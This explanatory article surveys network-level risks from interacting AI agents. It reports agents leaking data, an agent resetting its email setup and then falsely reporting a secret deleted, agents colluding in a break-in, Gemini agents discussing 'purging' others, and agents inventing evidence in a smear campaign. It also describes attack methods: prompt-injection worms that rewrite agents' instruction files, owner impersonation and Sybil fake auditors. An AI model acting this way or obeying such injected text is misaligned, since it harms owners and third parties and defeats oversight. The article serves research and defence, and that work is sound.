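# Systemic and network-level risks from deployed AI and how they are tested

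## What systemic and network-level risks are

Systemic and network-level risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are dangers that come from the way AI systems interact and from what they have in common. Developers mostly test a model on its own before release. In use, copies of that model exchange messages with other systems, compete with them for resources and depend on the same suppliers. Harm can follow even when every system has passed its own tests. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Research on these risks is new and borrows heavily from finance, epidemiology and computer security, which have long dealt with failures that spread.

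### Terms

An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan a step, act and observe the result without a person directing each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other software that uses a language model. A "harness" runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" supplies tools, memory and outside services. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a test of the model alone leaves out much of the agent. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

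A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. The agents may interact through direct messages or just through a file that both can edit. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found none that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions, but agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

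A *network-level risk* arises from interaction among AI systems, and testing one of them alone cannot reveal it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) uses the phrase and notes that an individual agent's reliability does not predict how a network will behave.

*Systemic risk* is older. As Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, recount, the term comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. They extend it to any combination of people and technology: a risk is systemic if the event would badly impair the system or a large part of it, or could do serious damage to social values, assets or goods. That covers a sudden blackout and also slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. In general, then, systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads far beyond where it starts,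 through connections or through reliance on a common component. (Systemic risk in EU law is a narrower notion, which attaches to the most capable general-purpose models.)

Network-level and systemic risks overlap, but either can occur without the other. If two purchasing agents drive each other into a bad contract, the failure is at the network level but harms only two firms. A faulty update to a popular model can disable thousands of services even if no agent has sent another a message. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on financial regulation, makes the same distinction between a "contagion cascade" and a "common shock". The two need different remedies. Cutting the links between agents stops contagion but does nothing about a common shock, while adding a second supplier helps with a common shock but may not reduce contagion.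 The monograph also describes common exposure among agents that share no model but react to the same conditions by the same rule, as trading programs from rival developers would if they all sold at the same fall in price.

*Ecosystem-level safety* is work on the safety of the whole set of interacting models, agents, platforms, users and rules, as well as each model. Who can do this work depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. For example, a company can redesign its whole claims-processing pipeline, but not a stranger's agent that writes to its customer-service desk.

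### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025) gives the broadest classification of these failures. It sorts them by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objective.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by further training two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. One copy learned the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule that they pull to the left. A second model described road scenes to both, and each chose a manoeuvre. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this training. Either rule works well if everyone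 follows it, so the failures came from combining the two. The experimenters deliberately chose rules that clash, so the result doesn't measure how often agents on real roads would meet such a mismatch.

*Conflict*, in the broad sense used here, occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The standard example is overuse of a shared resource. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

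*Collusion* is cooperation that is unwelcome because it harms others or because the agents' principals did not allow it. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins then rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their strategies to collude, although the price data do not show how the programs arrived at their prices.

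Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse with more capable agents, because these failures come from the agents' objectives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

Alongside the failure modes, the taxonomy has seven risk factors, conditions that make failure more likely whatever the agents' goals.

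| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent learned to distort a financial benchmark and so misled other traders |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or links alter the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly; its correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
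| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour harmful traits | Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined over simulated generations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a feedback loop | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010; trading algorithms contributed, though later studies found that they did not cause the crash |
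| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer act |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and synthesising chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
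| Multi-agent security | Having many agents creates new ways to attack and new things to attack | A capable model with safeguards and a weaker one without them produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts together, and in under 3% alone |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Perimeter involved no AI in the modern sense, and the chemical example is a conjecture, because emergent agency is the one factor for which Hammond and colleagues offer no case study. In February 2025, before agents were in wide use, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

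The taxonomy also groups correlated failure under network effects, alongside errors that pass from agent to agent, although correlated failure can occur among agents that aren't connected. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate category, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper's list of six failure modes is for organisations that control all their agents, and it emphasises ordinary unreliability, such as garbled communication, cascading errors and agents that confirm one another's mistakes. For most companies today, this list is probably more useful than the taxonomy.

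### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this formally for cases where a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the data alone, but they can together if they are connected, even though a check of each agent would have found nothing wrong. The proof is deliberately minimal and shows only that checking components one by one does not guarantee a safe system, not that systems of checked components usually fail.

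*Position* (2026) treats the pattern of connections between agents as the main factor in whether systems that deliberate in sequence or pool their judgements are safe, ahead of the models' alignment or scale. A simple calculation supports part of this claim.

Take an *agent worm*, a message that makes each agent that reads it carry out an action and pass the message on. Suppose that each affected agent sends the message to *k* others, and that each recipient complies and forwards it with probability *p*. The *reproduction number* *R*, the average number of further agents affected by each affected agent, is then

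*R* = *k* × *p*

If each affected agent affects *R* others on average, the expected number of newly affected agents after *h* hops is *R* to the power *h*. Suppose a forwarded message has a 90% chance of affecting the agent that receives it. If every affected agent forwards the message to one other, *R* is 0.9. The chain then survives six hops with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and eventually dies out. If every affected agent forwards it to two others, *R* is 1.8, and the sixth hop adds an average of 1.8⁶, or about 34, newly affected agents. This brings the average total to about 74, not counting the first agent. In an unlimited population, such an outbreak has only about a 1% chance of dying out on its own.

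The agents in the two cases are identical. A tester who sent the message to a single agent in each case would measure 90% both times and could not tell which chain would die out and which would grow, because *k* is a property of the deployment. This supports *Position* up to a point. But *p* affects *R* in the same way as *k*. Halving *p* to 45% with two forwards per agent brings *R* back to 0.9, so connections matter as much as components in this model, but not more.

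*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, uses the same model, known as a branching process, and concludes that cutting an attack's success rate tenfold doesn't reduce its spread if each message reaches ten times as many agents. Forums are a particular problem because a post reaches every other member. In a forum of eleven agents, each post reaches ten others, so *k* is 10 and any success rate above 10% raises *R* above 1, which means the spread grows. The paper estimates that this happens even with the most resistant current AI model it considered once a forum has more than ten agents.

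The formula assumes that uninfected agents never run out and that all agents spread the infection equally. Neither assumption held in the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents, while *R* fell below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrank, so the total number of infected agents grew roughly in a straight line. An average can hide a few agents that cause most of the infections. Repeated contact, capacity limits and approval rules also shift the threshold, which is why *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment rather than read off a one-step benchmark.

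A shared component can make many agents more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose that 100 agents each fail on 1% of occasions. If their failures are independent, the probability that all fail at once is 0.01 to the power 100, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If their failures are perfectly correlated, because a single fault in a common model stops them all, the probability is 1%. In both cases, the expected number of failures is one per occasion.

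Correlation changes how often agents fail together, even if each agent's failure rate stays the same. Suppose a hundred agents each fail on 1% of occasions. If their failures are independent, at least one agent fails on about 63% of occasions, but ten or more fail together less than once in ten million. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all of them work on 99% of occasions and all of them fail on the other 1%. The correlated agents would look much more reliable to an operator who counts the occasions with any failure. Averaging the results of a hundred separate tests would not reveal the difference, because the average doesn't show which agents fail on the same occasion.

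Agents that share a model still differ in their instructions, tools and data, so perfectly correlated failures are an extreme case. But partial correlation is enough for all of them to fail together. If each of 100 agents failed 1% of the time, and a tenth of each agent's failures came from a shared cause while the rest were independent, all 100 would still fail together about once in a thousand occasions. Reid and colleagues point out that operators can start many agents from a single specification and so copy one flaw exactly, which does not happen in a workforce of independently minded employees.

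### Kinds of test

*Red teaming* means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American strategists took up the practice in the Cold War, and the National Security Agency applied it to computers in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI developers for since narrowing it to a search for flaws in single models. They want teams to question the whole system, from the decision to build it through to its retirement, and they dislike defining the term as purely adversarial.

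Red-teaming a single model doesn't show how it interacts with other agents, which is a serious limitation for finding network-level risks. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. Microsoft Research has since red-teamed a live platform with more than 100 agents.

Other methods answer other questions.

| Method | What people do | What it can show |
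|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Search for a way to make the system fail, and adapt as they learn | That a failure is possible |
| Benchmark | Set fixed tasks and score every system by the same rule | How often a failure happens on those tasks |
| Simulation | Run agents in an artificial environment and vary the conditions | How often a failure happens under the chosen assumptions, and which conditions bring it about |
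| Stress test | Impose a severe condition fixed in advance, such as the loss of a shared supplier | Whether a failure is possible under that condition, and how far it reaches |
| Incident investigation | Reconstruct a real event from logs and other records | What caused that failure |

One successful red-team attack proves that the failure can happen. A success rate, such as the 43% for the two combined models, depends on the tasks and models the testers picked, which may be nothing like ordinary use. Failing to find an attack proves much less. If an agent resists 100 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since an agent with that weakness would resist all 100 roughly one time in twenty. On a forum of 40 agents, a 3% rate gives an *R* of 39 × 0.03, or 1.17, which is enough for an attack to grow. A clean record that would reassure the owner of a single agent may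 therefore be of little use to the forum's operator.

Benchmarks allow comparison, but they limit in advance what testers can find. Simulations can include the interactions that a single-agent benchmark leaves out, but Hammond and colleagues argue that more faithful simulations cost more to run and are harder to analyse. Stress tests suit common shocks because they need no adversary, but they cover only shocks that someone has thought of. Because each method has such gaps, Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that organisations combine several methods and expose a system to real consequences in stages.

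An incident investigation starts from a failure that happened outside a test, and it is the only one of the five methods that can explain a particular real event. Investigators can learn little from a single event about how often to expect another. The cause is also harder to find when several agents are involved. Reid and colleagues note that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, depending on what the system logged, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

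## OpenClaw agents on the open internet

OpenClaw is free, open-source software for running a personal AI agent on one's own computer or a rented server. It first appeared in November 2025 under a different name and took its present one at the end of January 2026. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, based on the project's telemetry. Agents with different owners could meet in the same chat channels and forums, although the owners had never agreed on common rules. No one controlled the whole network of agents, so it could not be tested before people began to use it.

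### How an OpenClaw agent works

A program called the gateway runs on the owner's machine and connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the code from February 2026, describes an agent that can run operating-system commands, control a web browser and start other programs. By default, an agent on a personal computer can also use all the owner's files and stored passwords.

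The model keeps no memory between sessions, so a few text files hold the agent's personality, operating rules and notes on earlier conversations. OpenClaw puts the main files into the model's context, the text the model processes before producing its next output. The agent can edit these files, including its own rules, so a conversation today can change how it behaves next week. Owners can also install "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace that scans them for malware but does not require anyone to review them. Every half hour, a timer called the "heartbeat" prompts the agent to work through a checklist without waiting for a message.

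The owner's request, the agent's rules and an email from a stranger reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing reliably marks who wrote which part. For this reason, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a structural feature of such agents rather than a bug that developers can fix. Suppose an owner asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains a request to forward the others to an outside address. The model has to work out from the wording and context that this request is only material to summarise. If it gets this wrong, a chatbot produces a bad answer, but an OpenClaw agent can forward the emails. The agent can also write the stranger's request into its own files, and OpenClaw will then load it again in later sessions. If the request includes an instruction to send the same text to other agents, it can become an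 agent worm.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, became famous in early 2026. Shapira and colleagues report 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, more than sixty times the number of OpenClaw copies active in April. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents interacting there at its peak in the tens of thousands. The lower figure is the better guide to the risk, because an account that never reads or posts cannot pass anything on to other agents.

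Moltbook's security was poor. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of the site's social network, cites a Reuters story from the start of February about a big security hole that the firm Wiz had found. The site had left its database exposed, along with 1.5 million API keys, the codes that programs use to prove their identity. According to a press report cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone could have taken control of any agent on the site. An attacker with that access could have reached a large share of the agents at once without a worm, by posting the same text from thousands of accounts. This would have been closer to a common shock than to contagion. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a March Reuters report that Meta had acquired Moltbook.

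The security hole also makes Moltbook weak evidence about what agents do on their own, since a person might have written a post under an agent's name. Even a post written by an agent may have started with a person's request. One of the agents Shapira and colleagues studied published a long account of how it had handled a secret, but only after its owner told it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Another agent then put the first agent on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. A reader who saw only those two posts could easily have mistaken them for a quarrel the agents started themselves.

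In the same study, people initiated most of what the agents did. The agents seldom used the heartbeat to pursue longer plans, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling explains part of this, but the pattern continued after an update fixed some of the faults. Because these agents ran in a laboratory, their behaviour can't be used to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook people initiated, but it suggests that people prompted much of what looked spontaneous there.

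*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report of malicious OpenClaw skills that installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a data-stealing program for Macs. This was ordinary malware that relied on people or agents installing the skill, and it did not need agents to pass it on to each other.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and invited other researchers to try to break them. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one Discord server. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual machine, unrestricted command-line access and permission to rewrite its own instructions, and most had email accounts.

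Twenty AI researchers from the laboratory and its collaborators took part. Most of the attacks came from people who had no administrative rights over the agent and could only message it on Discord or by email, as a stranger might.

The agents carried out most requests that did not look harmful, whoever made them. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told Ash the matter was urgent and received a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for a Social Security number that the experimenters had planted in its owner's email. When the researcher then asked for the whole message, Jarvis sent it with the number and the owner's bank details visible.

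The most complete takeover began when a researcher on Discord changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, took a new name and reassigned administrative access. Putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but many other services have no equivalent ID.

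Some failures were disproportionate responses. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole local email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the online mailbox. Another researcher, whose name Ash had published without consent, rejected each apology and offer until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner reversed that decision with one message. In another failure, ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each put an email server out of action. Quinn's answers on subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai broke off with an "unknown error" that came from the model provider rather than the agent.

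Everything described so far needed only one agent and one person, and fewer cases depended on having several agents. When a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That is a small amount, but neither agent had a rule for stopping, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. Another time, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of an identical agent and began to publish its source code for comparison. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

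The attack with the clearest network-level consequences began with a proposal to write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash helped a researcher draft the document and saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and Ash treated each later change as a new instruction. The researcher added rules presented as special holidays, which led Ash to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and a list of banned members, which led it to remove people from the server. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis without being told to. This would count as a worm only if Jarvis had acted on the document and passed it on, and the case study reports neither.

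After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to email a false and defamatory warning about a named person to all its contacts. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account was suspended at the time for unrelated reasons. One agent was enough to cause the harm, though more agents could have spread the accusation further.

Communication between agents also helped them. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two adapted the method to Mira's machine. When a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After the agents read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Nobody had asked them to do this. Blocking all communication between agents would stop the constitution from spreading but also prevent warnings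 like Doug's.

Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a message that would make other agents send out their identifiers and spread false information. The agent decoded the hidden instructions and refused. It also resisted instructions in an image and more than 14 attempts to fake administrator commands. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. These requests looked much more like attacks than the constitution did, which may be why the agents recognised them.

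One of the successes involved an unreliable check. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they checked the story by asking that same Discord account, which would have given the same result if an impostor had controlled it. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same evidence.

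The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples and did not record every failed attempt, so even a rough rate cannot be estimated. Several researchers had tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The results also cannot be used to rank the two models, because Ash appears in a large share of the cases and the researchers did not systematically repeat the same attacks on both models. The software was at an early stage, and the agents' owners may have been more forgiving than a company would be. But the agents ran on isolated machines with mostly fictional secrets, and someone who installs OpenClaw on a personal laptop has more to lose.

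### Agent worms, 2024–2026

Researchers had built agent worms before Moltbook existed. In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, whose name recalls the Morris worm that spread through the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when they draft a reply. A poisoned message contained text meant to override the assistant's instructions, a request to reproduce the message and a harmful task. If the assistant retrieved the message and complied, its email carried the same text to the next assistant.

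*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a test that used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages generated by an infected assistant compromised a new one. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to write to more than five uninfected ones for the reproduction number to exceed 1. The assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically for the infection to spread, but no user had to click on anything.

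Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari extended the idea to groups of cooperating agents with Prompt Infection, an attack in which a malicious prompt copies itself from one agent to the next. They noted that most earlier safety research had looked for weaknesses in models working alone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that infected AI coding assistants and used code repositories to persist and spread.

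In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues described a worm that infects unmodified OpenClaw agents, which they first called ClawWorm and later AgentWorm. The worm gets an agent to add rules to its own instruction file. OpenClaw loads this file when the agent next starts, and the rules then make the agent carry out the attacker's task and send the worm to agents it meets in shared channels. The worm can arrive through a web page the agent opens, a skill it installs or a direct message.

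The experiment ran 50 trials for each combination of these three routes, three harmful tasks and five models, or 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the worm, carried out the task after a restart and sent the worm on.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
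| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most reliable route of infection overall. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nine out of ten malicious skills, so a test that used only messages would have made it look far safer than it was. The worm succeeded least often against Kimi K2.5, but its success rate there rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% within three attempts. No agent removed the worm from its instruction file in 90 further trials with five restarts each.

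The worm could also travel through several agents in a row, averaging 4.8 hops through skills and 3.0 through direct messages in chains of up to five hops. A skill is a file that stays the same at every hop, but a model may rephrase a direct message, and the instructions became vaguer with each retelling.

Zhang and colleagues then tested defences on four of the models. Written safety instructions reduced the success rate from 65% to between 37% and 55%, depending on how specific they were. Blocking agents from using the command line stopped all the harmful tasks, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. An owner who checked only for damage would have missed these infections. OpenClaw's sandbox, an optional setting that confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, reduced the success rate to zero, because changes to the instruction file disappeared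 at the end of the session. The sandbox would also discard legitimate changes to that file, which may be one reason to leave it off. None of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it switched on, which is a bad sign even though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

After some adaptation, the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently developed program, in 57% of 60 trials. This suggests the weakness comes from a common design, in which the agent's instructions are stored in files that it can rewrite.

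The paper's projection for all 40,000 OpenClaw agents deserves less confidence than the trials. It assumes that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and that every agent runs the same model. Even with Kimi K2.5, the reproduction number is then 5 × 0.40, or 2, and about 95% of agents end up infected if owners clean 5% of infections per cycle. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice. The test channel had no other traffic that might distract an agent and no people who might notice something odd. The trials also included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

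### Spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested some of those models in August 2026. They studied "mind viruses", ideas or goals that an agent adopts and passes on in ordinary conversation. To find effective ones, they had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept those that spread best.

In their first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread. A love of whales and concern for AI welfare each spread fairly widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned their work, wrote programs to spread the idea and discussed "purging" agents that had not adopted it. The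 most serious step, an attempt to change settings on the cloud service that hosted them, occurred in one of 20 trials. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

The second setting resembled OpenClaw more closely. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in their files. Beliefs often changed as they passed from agent to agent. An argument for AI rights, for instance, became a general request that agents treat one another as real. Instructions to take a specific action survived better because they included a request to copy the text exactly. Four such instructions, ranging from planting an advertisement to deleting a user's files, spread steadily among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and warned the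 other agent. An agent's resistance to harmful beliefs therefore poorly predicted its resistance to harmful actions.

When the agent stored the text in the personality file, which OpenClaw loads automatically, the next agent became infected 55% of the time. When it stored the text in other files, the rate was 17%, mainly because the infected agent didn't bring the subject up. Agents with their own tasks also spread the text less, often because they got distracted.

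Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against texts the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. Some agents that had been warned persuaded infected agents to clean their own files. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited and relatively easy to defend against.

That is hard to reconcile with the 37% attack success rate that Zhang and colleagues measured under their strongest written instructions. Part of the difference comes from malicious skills, which the mind-virus study did not use, but direct messages alone still succeeded 35% of the time. The studies also used different models and warnings. The mind-virus warning described the general pattern of a self-spreading idea, while Zhang and colleagues told agents to protect particular files. Neither study tested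 the other's warning, so it would be premature to rely on a written warning where a sandbox is available.

A warning might do even less against influence that an agent cannot recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a concept makes a model favour that concept. It tested networks of six agents, connected in two different patterns, and found that one agent prompted this way could pass a bias to all the others. A filter that searches messages for the concept could miss the influence, because the messages need not mention the concept. However, the bias weakened as it moved through the network, so it is unlikely to cause a growing outbreak, though a small bias across many agents could still matter.

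None of these studies reports an agent worm that has spread outside a test. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) later tested spread across platforms, also in controlled environments, and the worm in Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents was part of a red-teaming exercise. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined real posts on Moltbook and found several attempts to start a mind virus, but no sign that any had been very successful.

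Tests on the researchers' own copy of the site help to explain why. Agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the harmful one. A forum lets each post reach more agents, but in these tests it also made each agent less likely to comply. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, using a hybrid in which a conventional program overwrote the agent's personality file. Public posts are also the easiest place to look, and a search of Moltbook would miss a worm that moved through email or private chats.

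## Microsoft's red teaming of a network of over 100 agents

In a study published in April 2026, Microsoft Research red-teamed an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been interacting for weeks. Unlike the OpenClaw network, the platform had a single operator. The researchers looked for network-level failures and could follow a message from one agent to the next. This makes the study the clearest example of red teaming aimed at a network, although it consists of case studies rather than measurements.

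### The platform

Each agent acted for a human principal. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and had different instructions and memories. As in OpenClaw, a heartbeat timer activated them, here every few minutes, so they could act without waiting for a request. They posted, commented and voted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded in a marketplace.

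The platform already had some protections. Agents voted on one another's reputation, and those with low scores lost access to certain tools. The platform also limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time of the tests, the agents had built up reputations and long conversation histories, which an attacker can exploit. Benchmarks that start with fresh agents don't include such reputations or histories.

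### A worm disguised as a game

In the first attack, the researchers tried to collect private data from one agent after another by messaging only the first. Their message described a relay game in which each agent was to retrieve its principal's private wallet data, send it back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

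The loop used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the victims' principals. It also consumed tool budgets that the agents might have needed for other work, so one message caused both data theft and denial of service.

The older equivalent of an agent worm is the computer worm. The Morris worm of 1988 exploited weak passwords, a debugging feature in an email program and a buffer overflow, an error that lets excess input overwrite a program's memory. An agent worm exploits agents' instruction-following, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes is also what makes them useful.

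Six successes out of six are weak evidence of how far the worm could have spread. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1 even if every agent complied. The true compliance rate could have been as low as 61%, since at that rate six agents in a row would all comply about one time in twenty. Even at that rate, the worm would tend to grow if an attacker edited the message to tell each agent to forward it twice.

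Members of the same team later wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) that single messages spread through more than 100 agents. But the original report describes six agents, on a platform with more than 100, and more than 100 model calls. Six is the safer number to use because the original report describes the test in detail.

### A smear campaign

The next attack aimed to ruin an agent's reputation without leaving a trail to the attacker. The researchers manipulated a trusted agent into posting on the forum an invented claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments, but never posted anything themselves.

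The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that started it by posting the claim wrote 108 of them. Its principal had neither written nor approved the post. Other agents made up evidence, including a report that the target had been "probing for access permissions."

This resembles two practices on human platforms: astroturfing, in which organisers disguise a campaign as spontaneous public opinion, and sockpuppeting, in which one person posts under several names. But the accounts in this thread belonged to real agents with different principals. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a related pattern in which harm spreads through recipients that behave correctly given what they read, such as lawyers who cite a fabricated case in good faith. Agents that only repeated the accusation fit this pattern, but those that invented evidence do not.

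The platform's protections did little to help the target. One post was enough to start the campaign, so the half-hour delay between posts could not prevent it. Voting made matters worse by making the claim more visible and penalizing disagreement. An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes, and agents with low scores could lose tools.

The researchers had prompted some of the 42 agents, so that number does not measure how readily a rumour spreads by itself. But some of these agents added new false details that made the story more convincing, which Ash, the OpenClaw agent that emailed an impostor's accusation to its contacts, did not do.

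### Three fake auditors

In the third attack, one attacker posed as several independent sources to make agents disclose sensitive information. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to influence a system that relies on the number of participants. Agents make such identities easy to create. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 human principals. People may have good reasons to run many agents, so this doesn't prove an attack, but the number of agents on a platform is a poor measure of the number of people behind them.

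The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which required only the standard registration. Each account sent the victim a differently worded message about the same invented audit. Each also named the other two as co-auditors who could confirm it, so a cautious agent that checked with them would be asking the attacker.

Many agents complied, but some refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential." One agent that complied received all three messages within eight seconds and answered with the names of five real contacts, summaries of their conversations, timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task.

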